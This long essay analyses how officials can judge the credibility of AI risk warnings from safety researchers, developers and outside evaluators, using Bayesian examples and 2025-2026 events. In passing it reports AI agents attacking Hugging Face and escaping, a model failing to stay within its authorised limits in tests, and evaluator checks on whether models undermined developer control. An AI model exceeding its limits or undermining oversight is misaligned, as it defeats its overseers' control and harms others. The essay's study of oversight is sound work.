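Surveys of staff offer limited evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who report concerns, surveyed people at the companies that build the most advanced models. Most didn't know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish these policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* also says that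 anonymous surveys show a fear of retaliation.

None of these findings concerns the fear of seeming biased. AIWI has also worked with Coventry University on a survey about what stops lab staff from speaking up. The survey could help separate the motives if it included a question about whether people would say more to a listener who already trusted their judgement.

### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have faced accusations of alarmism for much longer than AI safety researchers, and some of their predictions can now be checked against what happened. James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists were too reticent about how far the seas might rise. He recalled a lawyer challenging him to name one glaciologist who agreed with him that the seas were likely to rise more than a metre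 this century if emissions continued unchecked. He couldn't name one on the spot, although glaciologists had told him in conversation that they were worried about the ice sheets.

Hansen thought that scientists feared crying wolf, and that journals more readily accepted cautious papers with plenty of caveats. He also wrote that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels. Only some of this explanation has to do with reputation, and that part is closer to a fear of being wrong than to a fear of being taken for an activist.

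In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues drew on studies that compared projections with later observations. They found that scientific assessments had underestimated at least some of the main effects of warming, and that overestimates were less frequent. They concluded that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate, the opposite of what their accusers say.

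This is much better evidence than anyone has about AI, since nobody can yet compare forecasts of an AI catastrophe with the outcome. It is weaker evidence for Morris's mechanism, because Brysse and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes partly from scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion. A scientist who has absorbed those norms would write just as cautiously for readers who were certain she was unbiased. The precedent therefore shows that experts whom critics call alarmist can be understating a danger, but not why they do it. We also can't infer from it which way AI researchers err, because people in their field openly argue about a 90% chance of extinction and don't obviously share the norm of least drama.

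### Contracts, loyalty, tactics and doubt

Some AI researchers have kept quiet because they had signed agreements not to criticise their former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to AIWI, this put about $2 million in shares at risk, which was 85% of his family's wealth. AIWI cites a report that similar agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. After the terms became public that year, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. While the agreements applied, they were enough to explain why former employees said so little, without a theory about reputation.

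Loyalty is harder to document. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology first. An employee who believes this might keep a concern inside the company because publishing it would help a rival she trusts less. She would do the same even if every listener were sure of her good faith.

The evidence for tactics is stronger because people admit to them. Soares advised friends drafting SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, to say plainly that AI might cause extinction. The bill required little more than annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who really expected extinction would have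 asked for more than annual reports. He concedes that the outcome fits both explanations.

The drafter was protecting the bill, while Morris's adviser protects her credibility as a source. The two motives overlap whenever a blunt statement would get its author excluded from the next negotiation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would send the blunt version anonymously. An adviser worried about her reputation would gladly do so, but someone protecting the bill wouldn't, because she thinks the words themselves would defeat it.

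Some mild statements are sincere. Roughly half of the employees in AIWI's survey weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. An employee with that doubt who says a risk "may" need attention is reporting her signal accurately.

Contracts partly explain why former staff stay silent, and tactics explain much of what policy advocates leave out. Coxon's executives who want to "sound sensible" are the closest match to the models, but they could just as easily fear seeming incompetent as seeming biased. Fear of a reputation for doom bias plausibly contributes, but nobody has isolated its effect, so its size is unknown.

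### A letter with more than a thousand names

A researcher who worries about how a warning will look can issue it jointly with others. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A launch-day copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

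The number of signatures is less informative than it looks. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of staff listed on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall. If one employee in five were doom-biased, as r = 0.8 implies, biased employees would outnumber the signatures nearly five to one, so every signer could be biased.

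The official learns more from who signed. He may find it hard to believe that the chief scientists of competing companies, who have spent their careers building the technology, would all warn of danger regardless of the evidence. Their signatures should also change how he judges the next person who warns him. If the letter leads reticent researchers to speak openly, a warning from anyone becomes a weaker sign of bias, which is Loury's spiral in reverse. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expressed a similar hope, commenting that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that the others also want to slow down.

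The organisers got those names by keeping the text mild. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says one of their key moves was not spelling out the full extent of the threat. He quotes Soares, who called the result "softpedaling" and pointed out that "address emerging risks" is ambiguous. The phrase is an example of the deliberate vagueness that Loury described, because a reader may take it to be about models that hack other companies, while a signatory may mean the end of humanity.

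Two Anthropic employees signed the letter with very different views of the danger. Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he didn't think the current pace of development was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". An official who reads only the letter can't see this difference. He learns that many insiders want the option of slowing down, which is useful, but little about how likely they think a disaster is. The 70 comments on the launch-day list are more informative than the other thousand signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* used them to show how much the signatories disagree.

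Nearly one in four of the launch-day signatories (267) were anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified, which should prevent one person from signing many times if the checks covered the anonymous ones. The official can still treat the anonymous signatures as some evidence of how many people support the statement, but they lack the credibility a name could add.

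### A resignation

Coxon signed the letter in July and spoke out forcefully six weeks later. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

That is a good answer to the suspicion that warnings are marketing, but not to the suspicion of doom bias, because someone determined to warn whatever the evidence might also give up a great deal to do it. Suppose 80 researchers in 100 are good, and half of those see a danger. Another 10 are doom-biased, and the last 10 warn because it raises the value of their shares. If the good researchers who see a danger and the other 20 all warn, 40 of the 60 warnings come from good researchers, so r after a warning is 0.67.

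Now suppose the official hears a warning from somebody who gave up a lot by resigning. The 10 who care about their shares would never resign. If the other two groups were equally willing to resign, r would be 0.80. But if one in ten of the good researchers who see a danger would resign, compared with half of the doom-biased researchers, r would be only 0.44, and the sacrifice would make the official trust the warning less.

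So the inference depends on who is more likely to leave, and a good researcher has strong reasons to stay. Coxon gave one in a later conversation at Stanford. He said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might even go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

At the same event, the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him about the OpenAI shares he had kept from his earlier job. Coxon called them "blood money" and said he liked money. Reich thought giving up the shares would make him more credible, but it's not obvious that it should. Warnings like his could lose him money by leading governments to restrain OpenAI, in which case holding the shares is mild evidence that he is sincere. They could also make him money, if talk of powerful AI attracts investors. An official would have to know which effect is larger before drawing any conclusion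 from the shares.

Hubinger's reply probably made Coxon's claim more credible than the sacrifice did. Coxon had said what people inside the labs believe, and Hubinger, a senior person who still worked at one, confirmed that he believed it. This is good evidence about their beliefs but weaker evidence about the hazard, because colleagues who talk every day don't reach their fears independently.

### Reporting to someone who can check

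A researcher can also take her concern to an authority. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AIWI describes it as the first US state law to include whistleblower protections for AI. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. According to AIWI, a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still only a proposal.

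In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel where people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Legal protection against retaliation for such reports was not due to begin until 2 August 2026, so for its first eight months the channel offered confidentiality without that protection.

Both regimes work best for facts that somebody can verify, such as a test that a company skipped. They help much less when a researcher's concern is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who says "I think next year's models may be uncontrollable" isn't reporting a breach of the AI Act, and the statement may not be specific enough for SB 53. Company policies can cover more. At least one developer told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy covers credible concerns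 even when no rule has been broken, including concerns about loss of control (*Indicator Survey Responses*, Future of Life Institute, 2025). In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises staff protection from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith.

A promise like that also covers a doom-biased employee, provided she is sincere, so the official can't infer her motives from her use of the channel. He has to rely on what she sends him, and, as with the engineers' anonymous box, documents will help him much more than an unsigned opinion.

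Protection against retaliation can still help researchers who stay silent to protect their reputations, although it wasn't designed for them. When good researchers withhold half of their danger signals, they send 20 warnings for every 20 from biased ones. Suppose fear of retaliation accounts for half of the withheld warnings, and a law ends that fear. Good researchers then send 30 warnings for every 20 from biased ones. This raises r after a warning from 0.50 to 0.60, so researchers worried about their reputations have less to lose by speaking.

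Many insiders have gone to journalists, and AIWI has collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which they did so anonymously. Most of its examples are concrete, such as a report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. AIWI chose the cases from more than 70 and didn't ask the companies for their side, so the collection can't show how often such reports are accurate. Another report said that OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages to work out who could have leaked information to the press, and employees who believe it will trust anonymity less.

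### When the suspicion is correct

Sceptics reply that some of the people warning about AI really are biased. This is also true in the models, and the official is right to lower r after a warning.

There are reasons to think the share isn't trivial. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and an organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe will find it hard to announce that none is coming. Soares overstated the agreement among people who had studied the risk, and another reader corrected him. Mowshowitz mentions critics who attribute the joint letter to profit-seeking or delusion. He dismisses them, but their suspicion isn't absurd just because it suits people who oppose regulation.

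The official should look for signs that a researcher's message depends on her evidence, because a high estimate of the risk isn't doom bias in itself. Coxon and Hubinger both said that today's models can't cause extinction, which somebody who warned about everything wouldn't say. This is weak evidence, because an alarmist can easily say the same while warning about future models. Stronger evidence would be a researcher becoming less worried after good news. Kokotajlo, who is known for alarming forecasts, published more hopeful probabilities after the joint letter came out, although his update was mostly about how people would respond to the danger. A researcher could go further and say before a test which results would reassure her, as a pre-analysis plan would require.

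Even when a sceptic is right to suspect researchers of doom bias, the model never treats a warning as evidence that the hazard is unreal. If half of all researchers were doom-biased and the rest were candid, a warning would still raise the chance of a hazard from 50% to 58%. If all of them were biased, a warning would leave it at 50%. So an official who feels safer because people they distrust are worried is making a mistake.

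## The AI developer suspected of commercial bias

An official who distrusts safety researchers can ask the companies that build AI models, which know more about those models than anyone outside. But he may suspect the companies of *commercial bias*, a disposition to say whatever serves their sales, funding or regulatory position. He may think that they play down danger, because dangerous products put off customers and attract regulators. Or he may think that they play it up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful and frightened legislators may pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

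An honest developer may withhold true good news if the listener suspects developers of playing down risks, because reassurance would look biased. If the listener instead suspects them of exaggerating risks, an honest developer may hide a real hazard for the same reason.

### A lopsided mix of suspicions

When the manager suspected engineers equally of both biases, telling the truth was also best for an engineer's reputation. An official may hold one suspicion much more strongly than the other. Suppose he thinks that 60% of developers are good, 30% always reassure and 10% always warn. Half of all new models have a serious hazard, and a developer's own tests are right three times in four. Out of 200 models, the counts are:

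| | Hazardous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Good developers warn | 45 | 15 |
| Developers that always warn | 10 | 10 |
| Good developers reassure | 15 | 45 |
| Developers that always reassure | 30 | 30 |

Good developers give 45 of the 55 warnings that prove true, so a true warning raises r from 0.60 to 0.82. They give 15 of the 25 warnings that prove false, so a false warning leaves r at 0.60. If we swap the two biased groups, so that 30% always warn and 10% always reassure, the effects of warnings and reassurances also swap.

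| What the developer said | r if the official mainly suspects playing down | r if he mainly suspects hype |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that proves true | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A warning that proves false | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| A reassurance that proves true | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| A reassurance that proves false | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the official mainly suspects developers of playing down danger, a good developer that finds a hazard has every reason to tell him. But because of his suspicion, a good developer whose tests find nothing can expect r to end up at 0.65 if it warns him anyway and at 0.53 if it reports the true result. If he restricts models in proportion to the chance of a hazard, the false warning raises his expected loss by about 0.18 on the scale used for the pumps. A good developer will therefore give the false warning if it values a rise in r from 0 to 1 at more than about 1.45 on that scale.

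When the official mainly suspects hype, the figures are the same, but the developer is tempted to hide a hazard. A good developer that finds a hazard can expect r to be 0.53 if it warns the official and 0.65 if it doesn't.

Honesty can be best for a good developer's reputation even when the two suspicions are somewhat unequal. If 60% of developers are good, for example, honesty is still best when 25% lean one way and 15% the other, but not when the split is 26% to 14%.

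Having to say the same thing to everyone also helps keep the developer honest. Suppose it cares equally about a legislator who thinks companies play down danger and an investor who thinks they hype it. In private meetings, it could tell them different things, as the safety researcher could with the official and her colleagues. If it finds a hazard and can make only one public statement, a warning leaves its average reputation at 0.65 and a reassurance at 0.53. Telling the truth is again better for its reputation, so a public statement deserves more trust than a private briefing.

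As with the engineers, when a developer gives its first warning, the official can suspect it only of hype. In the first example, if the developer's first two warnings both prove true, r rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.77.

### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic has often warned about AI, and in October 2025 a White House adviser suspected it of hype. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads its policy work, had published an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly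 responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He promised to speak honestly about both risks and benefits, and agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should help people through advances such as new medicines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that he also mentioned the company's public praise for some of Trump's executive orders and a friendly meeting with the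 president.

This doesn't answer the charge, though it may have been good politics. A company using fear to win favourable rules would also say that it was honest and got on well with the president, just as Loury's disguised opponent would say that his motives were pure. Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't settle the matter either, since both a company that feared AI and one that wanted to burden its rivals would want it. Backing rules that cost Anthropic more than they cost smaller companies would be better evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking regulatory capture would avoid such rules. A listener can question Sacks's motives too, since venture capitalists may profit when startups face fewer rules.

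It is hard to say how much Clark's warning hurt Anthropic. It made an enemy of the president's AI adviser, and Amodei had to use part of his reply to establish that Anthropic was in good political standing. But the quarrel didn't permanently exclude Anthropic from the White House. In September 2026, the company joined other developers in signing Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety.

The suspicion did not go away. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amodei was again defending how Anthropic talks about risk, in reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised the company on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. A month later Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, so the suspicion hadn't silenced him. His persistence doesn't show whether he is sincere, since a good adviser with enough at stake and a biased one would both keep warning.

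### A warning that doubles as an advertisement

Anthropic's 2026 warnings about its own model Claude Mythos Preview met with the same doubt. Critics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time sceptic of large language models, thought the danger was overblown. In 2019, people had also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it cited a risk of misuse as its reason for releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages.

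Someone can think a danger is overblown without thinking the company is insincere, because people who work on a model every day may sincerely overrate it. A good record of predictions would answer the criticism that the company overrates the danger, but not necessarily the criticism that it is insincere.

Suspicion of hype is more natural when a developer warns about its own product than when it warns about AI in general. If a model can find software flaws that criminals could exploit, a bank would pay to have it find the flaws in its own systems, so the developer's warning also advertises the product. By contrast, Clark's fears about AI in general advertised his competitors' products as much as Anthropic's.

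For the same reason, a warning about one's own product may cost very little. Some customers will be nervous, but others will be keener to buy. The net cost of the Mythos warnings to Anthropic therefore depends on how much business it turned away because of them, which can't be judged from the warnings alone. A sceptical official would learn more from details that an outsider can confirm. A list of previously unknown software flaws is hard information because the affected companies can check each one. He could accept it from a developer he thought entirely cynical, although he might still wonder which of the model's failures it had left off the list.

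### A reassurance that an outsider checked

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speed-up matters because AI systems that help build better AI systems could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. The public report acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic let Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of its public report. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate of the acceleration factor in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that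 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

If we count the August statement as a reassurance that proved false, an official who mainly suspects developers of playing down danger would lower r from 0.60 to 0.33, while one who mainly suspects hype would leave it at 0.60. Counting the statement as false is too harsh in one respect, because 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true. The statement is better described as a choice of wording that let readers imagine a more reassuring number.

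The episode does count against the simplest version of Sacks's theory. A company that exaggerated danger at every opportunity would have rounded 1.97 up.

Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later in November. This gave it a motive, but one with no obvious direction, since investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, or less for one that regulators are about to restrain. Anyone who explains a developer's statement by its commercial interest should therefore say in advance which statement they expect that interest to produce, because otherwise the explanation fits whatever the developer says.

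METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. The second reason may be good, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also give it.

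### Giving up money to be believed

A developer that can't prove what it knows may still be able to show that it is sincere by doing something a biased developer wouldn't find worthwhile. The calculations below use the first official's mix of developers and assume that each developer has one new model.

Suppose the 30 developers that used to reassure everyone notice that warnings improve a company's reputation, so they start to warn too while they go on selling. Good developers find a hazard in half of their 60 models. Of the 70 warnings, 30 come from good developers, 30 from the imitators and 10 from those that always warned. A warning therefore lowers r from 0.60 to 0.43, and the chance of a hazard after one is 61%.

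Suppose a developer warns and also delays the model's release for three months, which loses it $3 billion in profit. A reputation for being careful is worth $2 billion to it in later sales and lighter regulation. The imitators won't delay, because they would lose more than they gained. A good developer that has found a hazard also cares about the harm a delay would prevent. If it values that at another $3 billion, it will delay. Suppose the 10 developers that always warn also delay, because they enjoy the publicity. Good developers then account for 30 of 40 delays, so a delay raises r to 0.75 and the chance of a hazard to 69%.

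The delay stops working as a signal if the imitators benefit from it in other ways. Suppose it also saves them $1.5 billion in legal costs, or wins them that much in publicity. They then gain $3.5 billion from a delay that costs $3 billion, so they delay as well, and r after a delay falls back to 0.43. The official needs to know the delay's net cost to the developer, and he seldom will. If the model wasn't ready anyway, the delay may have cost nothing.

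OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard the subtraction is. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The message was that OpenAI's own model wasn't safe to sell. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned in the meantime, and outsiders can only guess how much that was.

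The suspicions people voiced about OpenAI were mostly that it played down danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued the company in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Somebody who shares Bonta's view sees shelving a product as out of character for OpenAI, and so learns more from that decision than from the same decision by a company known for caution.

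But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another escape could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. An official who considers this shouldn't give OpenAI much credit for acting on conscience.

He should still take the decision to delay seriously as evidence about the model. A company that fears lawsuits holds back the models it expects to misbehave and sells the rest, so he can infer from its delays which models it considers risky, even if it cares only about money. A company that wants publicity might hold back a harmless model. A self-interested delay is therefore poor evidence of good character, but it can still be good evidence of danger if the company's motive is fear of lawsuits.

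### Letting outsiders in

An official can avoid some of this guesswork if someone other than the developer inspects the model. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that wanted the work inside developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

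Embedded evaluators could expose a dishonest developer, but they could also help an honest one by confirming good news that nobody would believe from the developer itself. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This reassurance was much more credible from METR than it would have been from Anthropic.

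How far to believe an evaluator depends partly on who chose it, and so far developers have made that choice. Suppose one evaluator in five is lenient and passes every model, while the rest are right three times in four. If the official picked an evaluator at random, there would still be a 33% chance of a hazard after a pass. If developers prefer lenient evaluators, and half of those they pick are lenient, the chance is 42%. After a warning, the chance is 75% in both cases, because lenient evaluators never give warnings.

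METR's criticism of Anthropic is therefore easier to believe than a clean report would have been. The criticism also makes METR's all-clears more credible. Once the official knows that METR doesn't pass everything, he can put the chance of a hazard after an all-clear at 25% instead of 33%. These figures assume he doesn't suspect evaluators of doom bias. If he does, he will discount their warnings as well.

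### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. But in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors have no formal control over its findings, but someone whose wealth is in Anthropic shares loses money if a report damages the company, and a charity that gets a third of its income from such people will be aware of that.

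Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that evaluators had published an open letter arguing that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this job.

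Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is sceptical of the nonprofits too. He describes a small community in which people move between evaluators, developers and charities, and much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the evaluators' own standard for conflicts of interest does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating for a job at the company she is inspecting.

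His facts about funding and careers show that evaluators have motives to be lenient, but not that they have been lenient. METR found that Anthropic understated its acceleration, which is some evidence against the strong version of his view, because we would expect captured evaluators to accept the company's wording.

### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Yet two people told Reuters that in early October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve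 whole reports.

Anthropic then softened its position. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, and METR is in the highest. That is an improvement on the exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

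OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo described its terms in some detail in a thread that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | What it can publish |
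|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
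| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The public won't see the full findings, but Transluce will give them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

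Evaluators also need to hear from staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, and it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

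A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account, but employees who believe it may tell evaluators less, regardless of what the contracts allow.

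Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The objection describes the terms fairly, but the work can still be useful, because a warning that got past these restrictions would be very hard to dismiss. A clean report would mean much less, since readers couldn't tell whether the evaluators had found nothing or hadn't been able to look.

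### The next invitation

Evaluators also have a non-financial reason to soften reports. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, and received more complete records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

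This is unusually direct testimony that experts who seem to want the public well informed chose their words with their later influence in mind. Suppose a harsh paragraph is worth 1 to readers, but publishing it makes a future investigation 10 percentage points less likely, and that investigation would be worth 20 to them. An evaluator who cares only about her readers will leave the paragraph out, because they would gain 1 from it but lose an expected 2. She reasons like Morris's good engineer, except that she fears losing her access to the company, not her readers' trust. In that respect she is closer to the Californian garages, which passed cars to keep their customers.

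This motive would remain even if she convinced the public that she is unbiased, because the public doesn't issue the invitations. A rule that stopped the developer from choosing whom to invite would remove it. The White House accord leaves that choice with developers. It asks companies to work with independent evaluators, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

Evaluators can make some omissions visible by committing in advance to what they will report. Apollo has named four claims it will test, including whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use, and has promised to say which questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers will then know where the gaps are and can ask why any promised answer is missing. But OpenAI and Transluce haven't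 settled the details of the fuller assessment they intend to begin in early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report before it knows what access it will get for the second.
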